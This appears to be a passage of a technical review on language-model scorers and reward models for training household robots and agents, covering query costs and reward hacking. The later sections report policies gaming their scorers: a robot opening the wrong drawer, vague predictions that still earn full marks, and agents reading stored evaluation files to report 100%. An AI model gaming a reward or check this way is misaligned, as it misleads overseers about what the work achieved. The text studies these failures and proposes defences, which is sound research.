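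The penalty doesn't replace good scores, because it depends on how often an action occurs and not on whether the action helps. In the example, it raises "find sofa" about as much as "open fridge". Lee and colleagues' sparse-reward robot had the same penalty and still nearly always failed. The penalty also doesn't protect against false positives. If the scorer wrongly approves a recorded action, training uses that reward as if it were correct.

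The designer also has to match $\beta$ to the scale of the reward. Replacing a single reward of 1 at the end with six scores of 2 makes the values roughly twelve times as large, so the same $\beta$ has a much weaker effect. Potential-based shaping lowers all 58 values in a situation by the same amount, which leaves the penalty unchanged. If $\beta$ is too large, the robot mostly copies whatever is common in the recordings. The later method *ACL-QL* (2024) adapts the strength of the penalty instead of fixing it in advance.

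Kumar and colleagues point out that the trained policy can still reach states that are not in the dataset. If the robot drops the cereal behind the sofa and no recording shows anything similar, its 58 estimates are all guesses, and training never applied the penalty to them in that situation.

### Asking the scorer during practice

In the live arrangement, the robot acts, software describes what happened, and the scorer rates it. The learner adds this score to the task's own reward before the next update. New situations are less of a problem because the scorer rates whatever the robot has just done.

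*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Lafite-RL. A simulated robot arm had to push buttons in one task and take an umbrella out of a stand in the other. Its actions were small movements of the gripper, not whole steps such as "open fridge". Every four steps, the software gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, the coordinates of the gripper and the objects. The model first requested the distances it needed. The software then prompted it again to identify the arm's current phase of the task and rate the movement as good or bad. A good move earned 1 point, a bad move −1, and an unclear answer 0.

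After 200,000 steps of training, the success rates over 100 test episodes were:

| Task | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Take umbrella out of stand | 68.7% | 26.1% |

Chu and colleagues trained each robot three times with different random seeds. The gaps are large, but two tasks and three seeds are limited evidence. They also didn't include a robot trained on a hand-written reward in the comparison. The simulator supplied exact coordinates, so one or two lines of code could have rewarded the arm for approaching the umbrella.

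The robot received 100 points for reaching the goal. An episode lasted at most 100 steps, which allows 25 queries, so the model's scores could add or subtract at most 25 points if only the queried steps received them. A failed episode could then total at most 25 points and a successful one at least 75, so success would bring a higher total than failure even if the model scored every action wrongly. The scores mattered most before the first successes, when they were the only reward that distinguished one movement from another.

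Lafite-RL is fairly reliable evidence that rough scores can speed up exploration, but weak evidence that a robot can learn from scores alone. Lee and colleagues report low results for Lafite-RL in their comparison, but they applied its three-level scale to fixed recordings, so those results don't test querying the language model live.

### Training a separate reward model

A reward model reduces the number of queries to the language model. The designer has the language model label a sample of situations, trains a network to predict the labels, and uses the network's output as the reward. The network produces a reward for every situation, including unlabelled ones, but that reward may be wrong.

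*Motif* (2023) trained its reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons by a language model, and didn't update it as the agent learned. This is simple and takes little compute, but the agent gradually moves away from the situations in the sample. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, measured how much this can matter in ALFWorld. They trained a small model to estimate how promising a situation was, using situations from a random policy, and tested it on policies that mixed random and expert actions. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the true values. Balancing the training sample between good and bad situations raised the correlation to 0.65–0.75, and training on situations from the mixed policies raised it to 0.78–0.85. A household robot that starts out clumsy will similarly give its reward model few examples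 of half-finished tasks.

The language model can keep labelling observations while the agent trains, so that the reward model learns about new situations. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) runs the language model on a separate computer during training. The software sends it descriptions of new observations, stores its answers, and uses them to update the reward model. The agent doesn't wait for these answers because the current reward model supplies its rewards. The reward for a new kind of situation may therefore be inaccurate at first and improve later.

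### RLAnything's combined reward

*RLAnything* goes further and trains the scorer itself. Its policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters that plays ALFWorld, and its scorer is one with 14 billion. For step $i$ of an episode, the reward is the outcome $O$ (1 for success, −1 for failure) plus the mean of three judgements $S$, each 1 or −1:

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_{i,j}$$

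A step that passes all three judgements gets a reward of 2 in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one. The policy makes eight attempts at each task. The software then adjusts each reward by subtracting the mean reward at the same step number across the eight attempts and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose all eight attempts fail. If the outcome is the only reward, every attempt gets −1, the differences are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task. If the scorer also approves the third step in two of the attempts and rejects it in the other six, the combined rewards are 0 and −2. The conversion turns these into 1.73 and −0.58, so the policy shifts towards the two approved steps. The scorer therefore provides a training signal even on tasks where every attempt fails, though that signal may be wrong.

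The method also doesn't add up step scores over an episode, so if an agent opens the fridge 19 times, the first opening isn't credited with all 19 rewards. But the method compares steps by number, and steps with the same number may not really be comparable. At step three, one agent may already be holding the cereal while another, which needed an extra search, is still looking for it.

The success rates in percent, with the share of steps that the scorer judged correctly, were:

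| Setup | Familiar kinds of task | Held-out tasks | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| Fixed scorer | 51.1 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| Scorer trained too | 55.6 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| Tasks adapted as well | 60.2 | 63.6 | 56.4 |

In the last setup, another language model made a task easier if the policy succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts and harder if it succeeded in more than 80%. For example, when the task was to clean a potato and put it in the microwave, the model replaced the potato with a cup, since the room contained more cups. Success on that task rose from 12.5% to 50%.

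The step accuracies need caution because another model, Qwen3-32B, produced the labels treated as correct, by majority vote over eight answers. With labels from gpt-oss-20b instead, the untrained scorer was right only 40.5% of the time. Its accuracy is worse than coin flips with either set of labels, so it is surprising that the fixed scorer was useful.

The rule for training the scorer is also biased. It rewards a judgement for having the same sign as $R_i$, and $R_i$ can never be positive in a failed episode. When the three judgements of a step differ, training therefore favours −1 after a failure and 1 after a success, whether or not the step was right. Failure flags can distort CoREN's rewards in the same way. The scorer's step accuracy still rose, so the bias evidently didn't outweigh the benefit of training.

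### What the step scores added

The policy learned from outcomes as well as step scores, so the rise from 44.9% to 59.3% isn't the effect of the step scores alone. Measuring their effect requires a comparison with a policy trained only on outcomes. *RLAnything* presents that comparison as learning curves, without final percentages. The researchers conclude from the curves that the combined reward works better than outcomes alone, and that training only on a trained scorer's scores can too.

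The closest available measure of how much the step scores help comes from an experiment that varied their weight. After 100 updates, the policy's success rate was 48.0% with a weight of 1/4, 54.1% with the normal weight of 1, and 53.3% with a weight of 4. Raising the weight from 1/4 to 1 added about 6 percentage points. This may understate the value of the scores, because when all eight attempts have the same outcome, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. SPA-RL, the method with learned step contributions described earlier, gained a similar 5 points over outcome-only training on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks.

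Step scores aren't always necessary, though. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model on groups of attempts, with a reward only for completing the task, and the model completed 97.78% of ALFWorld's tasks. That is far above the best result in the table, although the two projects differ in much more than the reward. A pretrained language model already succeeds at some household tasks before this training, so an outcome reward gives it something to learn from. A small network that starts from nothing, like Lee and colleagues' policy, needs step scores much more.

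### Choosing steps to imitate

A designer can also use the judgements without turning them into a reward. Zhong and colleagues first trained a policy with 770 million parameters to imitate ALFWorld demonstrations. They recorded its attempts, showed GPT-4 stretches of up to 20 steps with the result of each step, and asked it to list the helpful ones. They then trained a second model of the same size, which they call a language feedback model, to reproduce these judgements. This model picked out the helpful steps in new attempts in place of GPT-4, and the policy learned to imitate them along with the original demonstrations.

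The judge can score an action more easily after seeing its results than in advance. The small model also copied GPT-4 well in ALFWorld, with an F1 score of 93.2 out of 100. Its F1 score was only 43.9 in a street-navigation benchmark, but the policy improved there as well, from 57.5% to 59.7%.

| Training in ALFWorld | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% |
| Adding actions that GPT-4 proposed | 56.0% |
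| Adding steps chosen from Llama 2's judgements | 56.0% |
| Adding steps chosen from GPT-4's judgements | 64.1% |
| One round of practice in the test environments | 74.6% |
| Two rounds | 76.5% |

The gain from 62.6% to 64.1% is small. Most of the improvement came from letting the policy practise in the test environments, where the small model picked steps to imitate without further use of GPT-4 or new demonstrations. The last two rows therefore don't measure performance in places the policy has never seen, although the setup does resemble a robot practising in its new home.

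GPT-4 was more useful for scoring actions than for proposing them. Zhong and colleagues limited it to 100,000 output tokens for each use, enough for about 22,000 proposed actions at the benchmark's average of 4.5 tokens per action. Having GPT-4 propose the next action produced a worse policy than using demonstrations alone. These results come from an early version of GPT-4, which completed 3.0% of the tasks when it had to act without examples, so the gap between scoring and proposing actions is probably much smaller for current models.

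The results for Llama 2 show how much false positives can hurt a policy. People checked ten stretches for each model and found that all 22 of the steps GPT-4 approved were helpful, compared with only 18 of Llama 2's 56. Llama 2 tended to approve opening cabinets and drawers that had nothing to do with the task. In imitation learning, the policy copies wrongly approved steps along with the right ones. But false positives don't always do this much harm. In a benchmark of simulated science experiments, about half of the steps Llama 2 approved were wrong, yet the policy did almost as well as with GPT-4's choices (47.0% compared with 47.1%).

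### Counting the queries

The arrangements differ greatly in how often they query a language model. If the 8,000 recordings have eight steps on average, the numbers are:

| Method | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, recorded actions, five prompts | 8,000 × 8 × 5 | 320,000 |
| Offline, all 58 actions, five prompts | 8,000 × 8 × 58 × 5 | 18,560,000 |
| Lafite-RL, one task | 200,000 ÷ 4 | 50,000 |
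| RLAnything | 200 × 16 × 8 × 40 × 3 | up to 3,072,000 |

The last row multiplies 200 updates by 16 tasks, eight attempts, 40 steps (the maximum) and three judgements. The real number is lower because successful attempts end early.

Scoring offline takes fewer queries per task than Lafite-RL, which uses 50,000 for one training run on one task, with two prompts per query. The 320,000 offline queries cover 25 tasks, or 12,800 per task, and the designer can reuse the scores in any number of training runs. A live system has to query the model again whenever somebody changes a setting and restarts. Language feedback models need fewer queries still, because each answer covers up to 20 steps. If an answer takes 20 tokens, the budget of 100,000 tokens allows 5,000 queries.

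Assuming 800 tokens per query and $1 per million tokens, the 320,000 queries cost about $256, and scoring all 58 actions every time costs nearly $15,000. Offline and live querying differ more in time. Offline queries don't depend on one another, so at one second each and 50 at a time, 320,000 of them take less than two hours. A live run that waits one second for each of 50,000 queries spends almost 14 hours waiting. Chu and colleagues describe live queries as time-consuming and suggest querying only when the answer is likely to be useful.

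Caching can reduce query costs. The software stores each prompt with its score and checks the cache before sending a new query. Lee and colleagues' recordings should contain many repeated situations, since they all start from 25 demonstrations. Scoring every action at every step of 25 six-step demonstrations takes 25 × 6 × 58 × 5 = 43,500 queries, which covers every first mistake the robot could make.

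How often a cached score can be reused depends on the prompt. A list of completed actions makes almost every prompt unique, whereas a state description such as "fridge: open, holding: cereal" fits many histories. Different wordings of the instruction also prevent matches. Since the right action depends on the task, not its wording, the designer could score each step under one detailed instruction and reuse the score for all the vaguer ones. A cache would be nearly useless for Lafite-RL's arm, because its coordinates almost never repeat exactly.

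A cache also makes random errors permanent. If the scorer gives "grab creamy buns" a 2 by chance, new queries would average out the error over time, but a cache returns the same 2 in every episode. Averaging a few answers before saving the score reduces this risk and takes few extra queries. The cache should also be cleared when the prompt or model changes.

### Using the language model as the planner instead

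Instead of scoring actions to train a policy, the language model could choose the robot's actions itself. This takes one query per action, or six for the cereal task. At that rate, 320,000 scoring queries would cover about 53,000 tasks, or more than seven years of use for a robot that does 20 tasks a day. For a single household, then, saving queries is a poor reason to train a policy, unless a cache or a shorter list of prompts considerably reduces the number of scoring queries. Training can save queries if many robots share one policy.

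Delay is sometimes a better reason to train a policy. A network with 117 million parameters can run on the robot, without an internet connection. A two-second query to the language model would be far too slow for an arm that adjusts its grip several times a second, but the household may not notice the delay if the robot needs twenty seconds to walk to the fridge and open it.

Planners also improve whenever somebody releases a better language model, while a trained policy doesn't change until somebody scores the data again and retrains it. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the planner ProgPrompt succeeded on 68.0% of detailed instructions with the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3 and on 79.2% with the 70-billion version. The same switch raised SayCan's success rate from 4.8% to 73.6%. Their trained policy succeeded on 66.4%.

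In 2024, the retrained policy did better than LLM-Planner in a house where objects had been moved. LLM-Planner, using Gemini 1.0 Pro, received successful recordings from the changed house as examples, but managed 45.8% on detailed instructions, compared with the policy's 60.0%, and 0% on abstract ones. A current model would probably make better use of such examples, and a user can simply tell a planner that the cereal is now on the kitchen table.

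New appliances are harder for the trained policy than moved objects. Its network has 58 outputs, so if the household buys a dishwasher, there is no output for "open dishwasher". The designer has to add one, record episodes that use it, score them and train again. A planner may only need the dishwasher's actions added to the list in the prompt, as long as the robot can already carry them out.

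## When the trained robot pleases the scorer but fails the task

A scorer can pass every check before training and still teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Those checks cover only what the untrained robot does, but training makes high-scoring actions more common, including the ones the scorer overrates. Suppose the untrained robot takes an overrated action once in 1,000 steps. A random sample of 500 steps has a 61% chance of missing it, yet the trained robot may take that action at every opportunity. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without achieving the task.

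### Why an accurate scorer isn't enough

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. Training raised the robot's success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

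Before training, Robometer had scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. As in the earlier example of a robot handling the wrong object, the average hid this weakness. Most of the other failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour, the best policy is

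$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $r(\tau)$ its reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success. The following rough calculation gives every attempt the average score of its type and sets $\beta$ to 0.5, which produces changes of about the observed size:

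| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share by the formula | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failures | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47% | 47.6% |

Both kinds of opened drawer became more common, replacing low-scoring failures. The equivalent in the cereal task would be a robot that puts the crackers in the fridge, because each step looks like progress.

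The formula also gives designers a test to run before training. The designer lets the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, sorts the failures by type, and checks whether any type scores above the average. If the robot mainly chooses between two outcomes, such as stacking the right or the wrong cube, the designer compares the scores of those two outcomes instead. The test predicted correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one cube-stacking task that the test flagged, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

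A policy can only exploit a scoring error that it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge of maths answers deliberately built to accept any answer written outside the requested box. In one test, the policy began exploiting this error at training step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another policy, which produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts, never learned to exploit it. A household robot with 58 actions to choose from will come across most one-step errors early, so chance will do little to prevent exploitation. A robot trained offline can still exploit scoring errors, but only those in the recordings.

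### A large judge and a small model's empty predictions

A judge can approve worthless answers even when it is much larger than the model it judges. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what the text game ALFWorld would show after an action, on the theory that a model that can predict the results of its actions will also choose better ones. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rated these predictions rather than the actions, with the real observation in its prompt for comparison.

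In one example, where the action was to go to a countertop, the small model predicted that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or indicate whether anything about it was special. The real observation listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and several other objects. The judge gave the prediction a full score of 1.0, although the prediction named none of these objects and the prompt required a genuine understanding of the environment. The same prediction would fit any countertop, so the model can earn the reward without learning anything about kitchens.

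The researchers compared the judge with a simpler reward, which was 1 if the prediction was close enough in meaning to the real observation, as measured by a separate embedding model. They then had the trained models play ALFWorld:

| Reward for the predictions | Success rate in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the real observation | 32.6% |
| Judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5% |
| Judge, any value from 0 to 1 | 3.6% |
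| No training | 13.0% |

Training on the yes-or-no judge brought no clear gain, and training on the graded judge made performance worse. Reward hacking may not explain the whole drop to 3.6%, because the success rate also collapsed, to 2.9%, with the similarity reward when the researchers kept all the easy examples. But on a customer-service benchmark, where they trained a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, the graded judge raised the success rate from 31.9% to 33.7%, and the similarity reward raised it to 38.8%.

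People also rated predictions from before and after training on the similarity reward, without knowing which model had written them. The share of ALFWorld predictions that captured everything important for the task rose from 11% to 67%, so the training did teach that model something.

A robot that picks from a fixed list of actions can't raise its score by writing vague sentences. But a scorer that rates an action before the robot takes it can't check the action against a real observation of its result.

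### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign is an average score that keeps rising while separately measured success does not. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the reward predicted by a vision-language model increased throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for 40 robot tasks. The robots started from random behaviour and learned only from a model's progress estimates. They reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the scorer and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, estimated progress was high but the robot had made little real progress. With the researchers' own scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on videos of both good and bad attempts, the robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When this scorer failed, its estimates were more often too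 low or too noisy to guide the robot, which wastes time but doesn't reward the wrong behaviour. A version trained only on expert videos led to substantially more reward hacking because it gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. General models newer than GPT-5 would probably do better, but comparing estimated progress with real progress is useful for any scorer.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns this comparison into an alarm. Every 10 training steps, the researchers collect 200 answers and count the wrong answers of a given type that the judge accepts. The alarm goes off if their share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. Subtracting the starting value separates the errors the judge made from the start from those the policy has learned to trigger. For a household robot, the designer could run 200 test episodes at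 regular intervals and count those that score high but don't meet the goal condition. An offline learner produces no new episodes during training, so the designer has to run the test episodes separately.

A rising success rate doesn't prove that the robot is behaving as intended, since the rate also rose in the drawer experiment. The designer should therefore count failures by type and record how often the robot moves objects unrelated to the task.

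Repeated actions, such as the loop at the fridge door, are another sign. Longer episodes can be a sign too, but successful agents can also have them. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, trained an agent that averaged 33.7 steps per episode in simulated science experiments, compared with 13.4 for an untrained agent that had its full history in the prompt. The trained agent was much more successful, and its episodes were longer partly because it made fewer of the invalid moves that end an episode early.

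If the policy is itself a language model, the designer should also read what it writes. Remarks addressed to the judge, such as assurances that the task is complete, are suspicious, and so is text that happens to suit the judge's wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a valid but meaningless change to an agent that still raised its score because it fitted the judge's phrasing. As a simple precaution, the designer can show the judge only the action and the environment's response, without the policy's comments.

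### What the rubric leaves out

Even a scorer that follows its rubric perfectly can approve a harmful action. The rubrics described earlier rate how useful an action is for the instruction, and don't mention breakage, heat, privacy or people in the way. Suppose that the robot has put the cereal in the fridge and a child is reaching in for the milk. "Close fridge" is the correct next step, so it scores 2. The list of visible objects may not include the child, and even if it does, the rubric gives no reason to lower the score. The robot's 58 actions don't help either, because the eight behaviours they come from include no waiting. (They also include switching on but not switching off.)

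Benchmarks for household agents suggest this is a serious gap. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in simulated homes, including 450 hazardous ones that cover ten types of physical hazard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions, and that the highest risk rate on detailed hazardous instructions was 69%. The benchmark dates from 2024, so newer models may refuse more often.

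Refusing wouldn't help with the child at the fridge, because the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the situation. IS-Bench (2025) tests such cases with 161 household scenarios that contain 388 risks, and checks whether the agent deals with each risk at the right point in the task. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses some of its scenarios, such as cooking tofu near a blanket and cleaning a countertop with a wine glass on it. A trial is successful if the robot meets the task goal, and safely successful only if it also meets the safety goal. A designer can make the same distinction by adding safety conditions to the success check.

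The scorer could also answer a separate question about safety. *CAPSafe* (2026) prompts a model to classify a household action as safe or unsafe in its context, without rating its usefulness. As with feasibility, a separate answer is better than deducting points for danger from a single score, because a small deduction might not outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The question should list the hazards that matter in the home. The six types in *SafetyALFRED* (2026) are appliance misuse, falls, fire, property damage, spoiled food and unsanitary conditions, so copying that list would leave out privacy.

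Prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks. The policy can also learn to exploit the scorer's answer to a safety question. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend external limits and monitoring for physical robots, even with their improved scorer. For the fridge, that could mean limiting how hard the arm pushes the door.

### Checks outside the scorer

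The most reliable fix is to base the task reward on an outcome check that the policy can't influence. In the drawer experiment, this removed nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. If such a check supplies the task reward and the score is used only as a potential, the scorer's errors can't change which behaviour is best.

The policy must not be able to tamper with the check or read its answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that could open files in their workspace containing the results of earlier evaluations. In six sets of tests, the runs that exploited these files all reported 100%, while runs that did not scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A robot that can only move objects can't read files, but it may learn to tamper with the check by blocking a camera.

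A success detector that is a model doesn't meet this standard. Robometer's published training method ends an episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, attempts that opened the wrong drawer passed this threshold 89% of the time, while real successes passed it 73% of the time. Training with the method raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points. In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues describe a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave full marks to a video that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel.

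Retraining the scorer on the policy's newest behaviour can correct errors as the policy finds them. RLAnything's scorer, for example, became more accurate when it was trained alongside the policy. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the simulator's outcome labels. The classifier scored wrong-drawer failures below average, and training the policy on its scores raised success without making those failures more common. But retraining requires new labels, and a scorer tuned on a small set of them can seem more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge whose prompt had been tuned on 15 software projects agreed with people 80% of the time on those projects, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

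Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without labels. After each attempt, their software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place, renders the scene again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show that drawer as it was before the attempt. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair also helped on a real robot arm. In 120 trials each, policies trained on the original reward opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time and those trained on the repaired reward 10.8% of the time. Their success rates were about the same.

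The fix requires a simulator during training and an instruction that mentions the objects involved. "Once breakfast is complete, stow the leftovers" mentions neither the cereal nor the fridge, so a designer would first have to work out which objects the task involves.

### Rules instead of a judge

Ordinary program code can do some of the scorer's work, most simply by subtracting points for behaviour that is almost never useful. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that repair software. The agent received 1 or −1 for the final outcome and a smaller reward for each stage of the work, based partly on a language-model judge. The agent could exploit the judge by looking busy, for instance by running the same test several times when a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix. The researchers added symbolic checks (exact rules that a program can evaluate)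 for repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and similar patterns. A step that breaks a rule gets at most −1, and a step that breaks none gets no bonus, so the agent can't earn anything from the checks.

After 30 training steps, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 56.0% of the test problems when trained with the checks and 49.4% when trained without them. The model trained without the checks issued 66.8% more repeated commands than before training, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with them. This is one comparison on coding tasks, but the method would be easy to transfer. A household version could subtract a point whenever an action changes nothing or returns the house to an earlier state. It should compare states as well as action names, because a robot that puts away two boxes of cereal one at a time needs to repeat the same actions.

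Xie and colleagues replaced the language-model judge during training with reward rules that GPT-5.5 drafted and people checked. The rules use information from a program that tracks the agent's progress in ALFWorld, including what it holds, where it has looked and which subgoal comes next. The agent earns 3 points for success and 1 point for completing a subgoal. It loses 0.3 for an invalid action, 0.2 for repeatedly making no progress, 0.1 for returning to a location and 0.01 for every step.

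An agent with 8 billion parameters first imitated demonstrations and then practised with this reward. Its success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 61.7% to 89.6%. This gain can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the agent also received the reward for success. The effect of adding the rules was measured separately in a simulated web shop, where practice with only the final reward led to 72.2% success and adding the rules raised this to 76.8%.

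For robots that write out a complete plan in advance, a program can compare the plan with a correct reference plan. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model this way in *RoboGPT-R1*. Most of the reward is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, divided by the length of the reference plan. If the model forgets "open fridge" in the cereal task, its other five steps still match in order, so this part of the reward is 5/6. A comparison position by position would give only 3/6, because every later step is in the wrong place.

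With this reward, average success on household tasks based on ALFRED rose from 42.0% to 55.3%, and success on the long tasks rose from 26% to 50%. Position-by-position matching raised the average to only 43.7% and lowered success on long tasks to 20%. However, the method needs a reference plan for every training task, and the trained model succeeded on only 22% of tasks in an unfamiliar simulator.

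### The case against fixed rules

A person who writes a reward rule can easily miss a way to exploit it. In *RoboGPT-R1*, Liu and colleagues warn that simple matching rewards a model for writing longer plans, but their formula has the same weakness because it divides by the length of the reference plan and ignores the length of the model's plan. A plan that goes through all 58 household actions six times contains every six-step plan in the right order, so it would earn full marks for accuracy. The success rates suggest that their model didn't learn to do this. Dividing by the length of the longer plan would prevent the exploit.

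The rules for ALFWorld may contain a loophole too. An agent earns 1 point for completing a subgoal and loses 0.3 for going backwards late in a task. If the program lets the same subgoal count twice, an agent could gain points by repeatedly picking up an object and putting it back. Xie and colleagues prevent this in their science experiments by rewarding each milestone only once.

Rules can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues tried setting the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

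Writing good rules takes effort for each kind of task, and language models can't yet be relied on to do all of it. When GPT-5.4 wrote both the tracking program and the reward rules for the web shop, the trained agent succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the version designed with more human involvement. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate computer screens, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off between reliable rewards and rewards that scale to many tasks. They consider rewards based on observable evidence easier to audit, but still incomplete and possible to game. Unlike a set of rules, a scorer can be applied to a new instruction right away, and it may give a low score to an action that no rule mentions.

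Stronger scorers also make fewer of the known errors. A current model is less likely than a 2023 model to approve grabbing an apple that isn't there, or to mistake a hovering toy for one the robot has put down. But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and rewards that take the correct answer into account reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language models that judged school maths without being given examples were easy to exploit.

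A policy also doesn't need to be very capable to find a scorer's errors. The drawer policy had about 250 million parameters and learned to open the wrong drawer by trial and error. A designer with a strong scorer can reasonably drop rules that only correct mistakes the scorer no longer makes, but there is little reason to drop the repetition penalties or the independent outcome check, because they take so little computation.
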